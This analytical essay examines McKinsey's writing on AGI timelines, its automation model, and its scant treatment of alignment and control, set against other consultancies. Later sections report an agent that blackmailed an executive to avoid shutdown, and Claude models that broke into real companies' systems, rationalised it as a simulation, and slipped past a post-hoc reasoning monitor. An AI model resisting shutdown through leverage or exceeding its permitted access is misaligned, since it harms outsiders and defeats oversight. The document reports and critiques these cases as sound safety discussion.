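Newer surveys have used somewhat different questions. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answer does not indicate when they expected AGI. Later in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that AI would progress very rapidly by 2030, outperforming any human software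 engineer and compressing years of research into weeks. Their average estimate was about 23 percent. Both surveys predate the models released in 2026.

### OpenAI's claim

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. However, NDTV noted that OpenAI did not formally declare AGI in its official documentation for Astra.

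OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim and uses its own definition of AGI. Its charter, quoted in *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". McKinsey's 2024 definition requires far more, including empathy.

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers who disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that it arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the field's early researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. His objection matters for the primer's definition, which requires a system to be as capable of learning as a human. If that includes learning from as little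 material as a human does, Astra does not meet the definition.

OpenAI's announcement does not settle whether AGI exists, but it makes "decades away, at the very least" a poor description of expert opinion. The head of one leading laboratory sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and the president of another thinks it is already here.

### The McKinsey Global Institute's model

OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, and since 2017 MGI has been estimating how much of that work machines can do. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) divides about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 work activities, such as "communicating with others about operational plans or activities". For each activity, MGI rates which of 18 capabilities are needed and how well a person must perform them. The capabilities include understanding language, logical reasoning, fine motor skills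 and sensing emotion.

MGI then asks experts when technology will match a median human in each capability, and when it will match the top quarter of people. An activity becomes technically automatable once technology has reached the required level in every capability it needs:

technical date = latest date among the required capabilities

The model adds three delays between when a task can be automated and when employers automate it. First, someone must build a working product. The product must then cost no more than the workers it would replace, which happens later in countries with lower wages. Finally, the technology spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. MGI assumes this last stage takes 8 to 27 years, based on how long earlier technologies took to spread.

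This table uses the marking of student essays as an example of how the steps fit together. The 8 to 27 years come from MGI, but all the dates and the development time are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write clear comments, median level | 2022 | |
| Reason logically, median level | 2025 | |
| Understand language, top-quarter level | 2026 | Technically automatable in 2026 |
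| Build a product | 3 years | On sale in 2029 |
| Match the cost of a lecturer's time | 2031 | Adoption begins in 2031 |
| Spread among universities | 8 to 27 years | Adoption complete between 2039 and 2058 |

If the experts decide that machines had already reached the required level of language understanding in 2023, the technical date moves only one year earlier, to 2025, because reasoning is now the last capability to arrive. Adoption still begins in 2031 because cost delays it. A breakthrough in one capability can therefore greatly affect some activities without changing others.

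### The revisions

Generative AI forced MGI to change its estimates considerably between 2017 and June 2023.

| Estimate | Earlier | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest year for median human language understanding | 2027 | 2023 |
| Working time that existing technology could automate | About 50% | 60–70% |
| Half of working time actually automated | 2035–2070 | 2030–2060 |
| Midpoint of that range | 2053 | 2045 |

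The language estimate matters most here because McKinsey estimated that about 40 percent of work activities need at least a median understanding of language. MGI had given 2027 as the earliest year in which machines might match a median person at understanding language, which was four years too late. McKinsey's estimate of the share of management work that technology could automate rose from 16 percent to 49 percent.

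The experts' early and late dates also moved closer together, which MGI took as a sign of greater confidence. This seems strange, because the experts had just seen a major capability arrive before the earliest date they had thought possible. That was a reason to widen the range, at least on the early side.

In November 2025 Yee and colleagues estimated that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US working hours. This estimate and the 2023 estimate of 60 to 70 percent differ in coverage and scenario, so the lower figure does not show that machines had become less capable. The 57 percent covers only the United States and uses the "late" scenario, which is based on more cautious expert estimates. The 60 to 70 percent is global, and Yee and colleagues attribute it to the "early" scenario. The early figure for the United States is 65 percent, which is within the 2023 range.

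Readers could easily miss this because the 65 percent appears only in the small print under the charts. Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) used the cautious scenario again in MGI's companion report on Europe, which puts the share at 58 percent across ten countries.

These percentages are not forecasts of job losses. MGI expects adoption to take decades, and there is some historical evidence for this. Yee and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread and that only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud by 2023.

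But AI could also shorten some of the delays in the model. Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so according to Franzen developers no longer need to build a separate connection for every program. If that works reliably, products for office tasks could take much less time to build. A range based on how earlier technologies spread may then be too late.

### Does the explainer contradict the model?

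MGI's model does not, strictly speaking, forecast AGI. It covers a fixed list of business tasks and treats each capability separately. A machine could match a median person in all 18 capabilities and still be unable to combine them in an unfamiliar situation, or to learn a job that is not on the list.

The 2045 midpoint is weak support for the explainer, even though it was two decades away in 2024, because it includes the time needed to build products, bring down costs and persuade employers to buy them. AGI would exist as soon as someone had built it, even if no company used it. MGI's technical dates are therefore a better comparison, and MGI had just moved one of the most important of them from 2027 to 2023.

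McKinsey almost certainly knew about the change. The explainer lists the 2023 report as a reference, and the eleven colleagues it recommends as contacts on AGI include six of the report's eight authors. The 18 capabilities also overlap heavily with the explainer's list of abilities AI still lacked. MGI had found that its experts' forecasts for language were too slow, which was good evidence that forecasts for the rest of the list might be too. McKinsey could still have thought AGI was probably decades away, but it had little basis for adding "at the very least".

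In 2025, Yee and colleagues asked how close AI agents and robots were to matching "all economically relevant human capabilities". They said machines would still need to adapt across contexts, master fine motor skills, work together reliably at scale, exercise social and moral judgment and take responsibility for outcomes, all at an acceptable cost and risk. They did not estimate when that might happen.

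## How far does McKinsey engage with safety and control?

Much of the worry about AGI concerns alignment and loss of control. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. The two are linked because a system with the wrong aim can do only limited harm if someone can switch it off. Neither McKinsey text discusses either problem, although several passages come close.

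### Fear, robots and governance in the primer

Berruti and colleagues open with warnings about a threat to civilisation, and their only response to these is that AGI is decades away. That might reassure a reader who fears an imminent catastrophe, but it is no reason to think that AGI would be safe when it arrived.

The 2020 executive primer comes closest to explaining the fear of AGI under "Creativity", where it mentions the theory that human-level AI would rapidly improve itself. It responds that AI would first have to be able to rewrite its own code. This treats self-improvement as one more ability that AI lacks, so the reassurance weakens as AI gains it. The primer leaves out the condition that the mathematician I. J. Good attached when he set out the theory in 1965, which was that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

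Elsewhere the primer treats fear as an obstacle to adoption. It says that people must want to interact with robots "and not fear them", and that they will probably bond only with robots that look human. But looking friendly does not make a robot safe, and people may be less careful around a robot they like.

The primer has one sentence on governing AGI, which advises executives to begin considering "the right governance, conditions, and boundaries for success". It gives no example of a boundary. The primer also mentions governance in its advice on spreading technology beyond the IT department, where it recommends rules that "encourage rather than stifle innovation".

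Two phrases in the primer's recommendations could mislead a reader who knows the safety literature. The primer uses "human in the loop" for technology that makes workers more productive, such as software that assists call-centre staff, whereas the phrase often means a person who can approve or veto what a machine does. It uses "existential risks" for threats to a company, although the term usually refers to threats to the survival of humanity.

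*Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, which McKinsey published a year before the primer, gives a more useful account of human oversight. It describes a European bank that identified cases in which an employee had to check an AI recommendation before a customer received it. The bank also required fallback plans in case a model's performance drifted. Another institution banned algorithms that were too opaque to inspect, and accepted some loss of predictive power as a result. The article is about privacy, bias, security and accidents, and mentions general intelligence only as a "holy grail". But the primer could have borrowed its main lesson, that keeping control of a machine can be worth some loss of performance.

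### Three more risks in 2024

McKinsey added a recommendation on "ethical and security implications" to the explainer, naming cybersecurity, data privacy and algorithm bias. The advice has little to do with AGI in particular, because a bank with a customer database and a credit-scoring model already has to deal with all three, though AGI might make them worse. The explainer also keeps the sentence on governance almost word for word, and still uses "existential risk" to mean a danger to a business.

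The explainer drops the primer's opening about a threat to civilisation, although public debate about it had grown much more intense. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments and questioned whether humanity should gamble with control over its own future. It also describes a one-sentence statement from that May, with hundreds of well-known signatories, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton and Hassabis, whom the primer had cited to show that AGI was not close, both signed the statement ten months before the explainer came out.

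McKinsey published a guide to the risks of generative AI in the same month as the explainer. The updated version, reprinted in McKinsey (2025), lists eight categories of risk, including malicious use, infringement of intellectual property and reliance on third parties. It does not list loss of control, though it acknowledges "broader debates" about whether developing AI is possible or desirable. Lareina Yee, one of the guide's five authors, is also among the experts the explainer recommends on AGI. McKinsey therefore had a fuller list of risks than the explainer gave, but even that list was about running generative AI in a company.

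### Is there a good reason for the omission?

McKinsey's 2020 primer could have drawn on existing work about safety and control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would share reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simple example in *Human Compatible*, published six months before the primer. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Russell proposed building machines that are unsure what people want, because they would have a reason to accept correction.

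Some AI researchers reject this worry. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution that engineers need not build into machines. Russell's example is meant to answer this argument, since the robot needs only a task and enough intelligence to see what would interrupt it. Whether real systems would reason this way was an open question in 2020. Berruti and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, though they could have done so in a paragraph and they quote three people close to it: LeCun, and Marcus and Davis, whose book *Rebooting AI* is subtitled *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*.

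The primer does have a defence. It sets aside the wider impact of AI because others had already written a great deal about it, and it was written for executives who run factories and call centres. Those readers cannot solve alignment, and an eight-page guide has to leave something out. However, the primer describes the omitted subject as "carefully managing the transition to a more automated world", which sounds more like retraining workers than keeping control of machines. It also names no sources on the subject.

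The defence also fits badly with the primer's own expected-value argument for paying attention to AGI. An executive who accepts that even a small chance of AGI matters as a business opportunity cannot dismiss the danger of it going badly wrong merely because that is unlikely.

By 2024 McKinsey could have quoted the AI Impacts survey, in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These are rough guesses, like the survey's dates for AGI, but McKinsey had asked executives in its 2020 primer to act on guesses of the same kind.

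Executives also make decisions that affect safety. The primer suggests buying a stake in an AI company, and before doing so they could ask how the company tests for dangerous behaviour and who has the authority to halt a system.

### Other consultancies

Three of McKinsey's competitors have also published guides to AGI, but only Bain's discusses control. Its undated explainer, *What is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, lists "Existential risk and control" first among four concerns. In two short paragraphs, Bain warns that an AGI whose goals conflict with human interests "even subtly" could cause irreversible outcomes. It says people must be able to restrain or deactivate such a system, but that restrictions might not work against a sufficiently intelligent one. The explainer does make readers aware of the problem, though its advice on preparing for AGI is much vaguer and ends in a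 sales pitch.

Accenture's *The Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) covers business uses, such as a chatbot that offers a wheelchair when told that a passenger has crutches, and doesn't discuss safety or control. Accenture argues that full AGI would usually be "overkill", since a digital waiter needs information only about the menu and the customers.

A 2026 BCG article treats AGI as a question of economics and regulation. It reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing the technology. It also reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models because of the risk of cyberattacks, then later reversed the order. BCG uses these events to show that regulation might keep AGI from becoming widely available. The article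 does not discuss whether an AGI might have the wrong aims.

BCG also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the primer about unlikely events with enormous consequences. It argues that no company can prepare for true AGI, which would make knowledge work obsolete, so chief executives should plan for a future in which AI remains uneven. That may be sensible corporate strategy, since a company gains little by planning for a world in which it has no customers. But it is a poor reason to ignore safety, because people can try to make a dangerous outcome less likely even if they could not cope with it afterwards.

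McKinsey's omission is therefore common among consultancies, at least in this small sample. Bain's explainer shows that the business format did not require it.

### McKinsey's later work on AI agents

McKinsey has since written much more about controlling AI, though under the heading of agents rather than AGI. Its *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, a playbook for technology leaders from October 2025, calls agents "digital insiders" because, like employees, they work inside a company's systems with some level of authority. It describes five new sources of risk, each with an invented example. Three involve errors or carelessness, as when an agent mistakes a loan applicant's debt for income and the agents that use its output then approve a risky loan. The other two involve an attacker who takes over an agent or forges its identity.

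None of the five examples involves an agent that understands its instructions and acts against them. According to the playbook, agents can cause harm unintentionally, through "poor alignment", or deliberately, if someone compromises them. This leaves out an agent that nobody has compromised but that knowingly takes a harmful step to finish its task.

The practical advice covers more than the examples do. McKinsey tells companies to simulate agents that depart from their objective or are "intentionally malicious", to have ways of terminating them, and to run them in closed environments with limited network access. It also recommends keeping records of an agent's actions and intermediate reasoning. None of this advice appears in the explainer.

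The playbook's most striking figure, that 80 percent of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, is weaker than it looks. It closely matches a finding by SailPoint (2025), which sells security software for managing access by people and AI agents. SailPoint surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities, and 80 percent of companies said their agents had taken "unintended actions", such as opening systems without authorisation. An unintended action might be a serious breach of instructions or the result of a badly set permission.

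For comparison, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) found that about 8 percent of organisations reported an AI-related incident. The two surveys covered different things, and a company may not count every unintended action as an incident. Still, the tenfold gap suggests that anyone quoting the 80 percent figure should explain what it includes.

For the trust survey, McKinsey questioned people working on AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. It scored each organisation's practices on a four-level scale, and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Only about 30 percent reached level three in governance or in controls on agents. Organisations where someone was clearly responsible averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 where nobody was.

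In the introduction, McKinsey says companies must now worry about AI "doing the wrong thing", such as misusing tools, as well as saying the wrong thing. McKinsey added agent controls to the survey as a category this year. But respondents most often named inaccuracy (74 percent) and cybersecurity (72 percent) as highly relevant risks. The scores also measure a company's procedures, so they cannot show whether its agents follow instructions.

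McKinsey's broader annual survey has even less on the subject. Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Their list of risks that companies were working to reduce includes "unauthorized or unintended action", which again combines disobedience with accidents. The companies that gained most from AI were much more likely than others to be working on this risk, but that group had only 92 respondents. The researchers also asked whether companies had decided when a person must check a model's output, and gave ensuring accuracy as the example. Since 2020, keeping a human in the loop has become a form of checking, but mainly for mistakes.

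McKinsey's clearest example of an agent acting against its users is in the March 2026 podcast *Trust in the age of agents*. Rich Isenberg, a partner who co-wrote the playbook, describes a simulation run by Anthropic in which an agent with access to company emails learned that an executive planned to shut it down. Nobody had hacked the agent, but it found evidence that the executive was having an affair and tried to blackmail him. This is very close to Russell's coffee robot.

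Isenberg concludes that companies should log what agents do, and later recommends automatic kill switches because agents act too fast for people to decide in time. Both are good ideas. His comparison of an agent to a toddler near a staircase is less helpful, because it doesn't account for behavior such as searching an executive's emails for leverage.

He also garbles an example about an Anthropic agent, which he says threatened to appear at a customer's front door in a blue coat and red tie. In Anthropic's account, the agent was running a small office shop and made an odd but unthreatening promise to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie.

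The interviewer then asked what new categories of risk AGI and quantum computing might bring. Isenberg answered with five questions for boards about the AI agents they already have, such as whether the company has a complete inventory of them and a real plan for undoing their actions. These are questions boards should ask, but they don't address the risk specific to AGI, which is that a system could be capable enough to resist having its actions undone.

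### When Claude attacked real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with one copy of a model working alone.

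Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It found a disposable email service, opened an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

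Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it attributed them to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

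In these incidents, the models kept to the tasks they had been given, did not hide what they did, and in some cases tried to stop. They were running without the usual safeguards, in exercises that called for hacking, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is judging its own products here, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Even so, neither of McKinsey's AGI texts would prepare a reader for such a case, in which a company's own AI attacked outsiders. The explainer's cybersecurity advice is to protect the company from attackers. The primer's reassurance that AGI is far off does not help either, because the models did real damage whether or not they count as AGI.

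The 2025 playbook is more useful. It recommends cutting test environments off from the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented the incidents. It also recommends recording an agent's reasoning, but reviewing that record afterwards can fail to detect harm. Anthropic tested a monitor that works this way, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as causing no real harm. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
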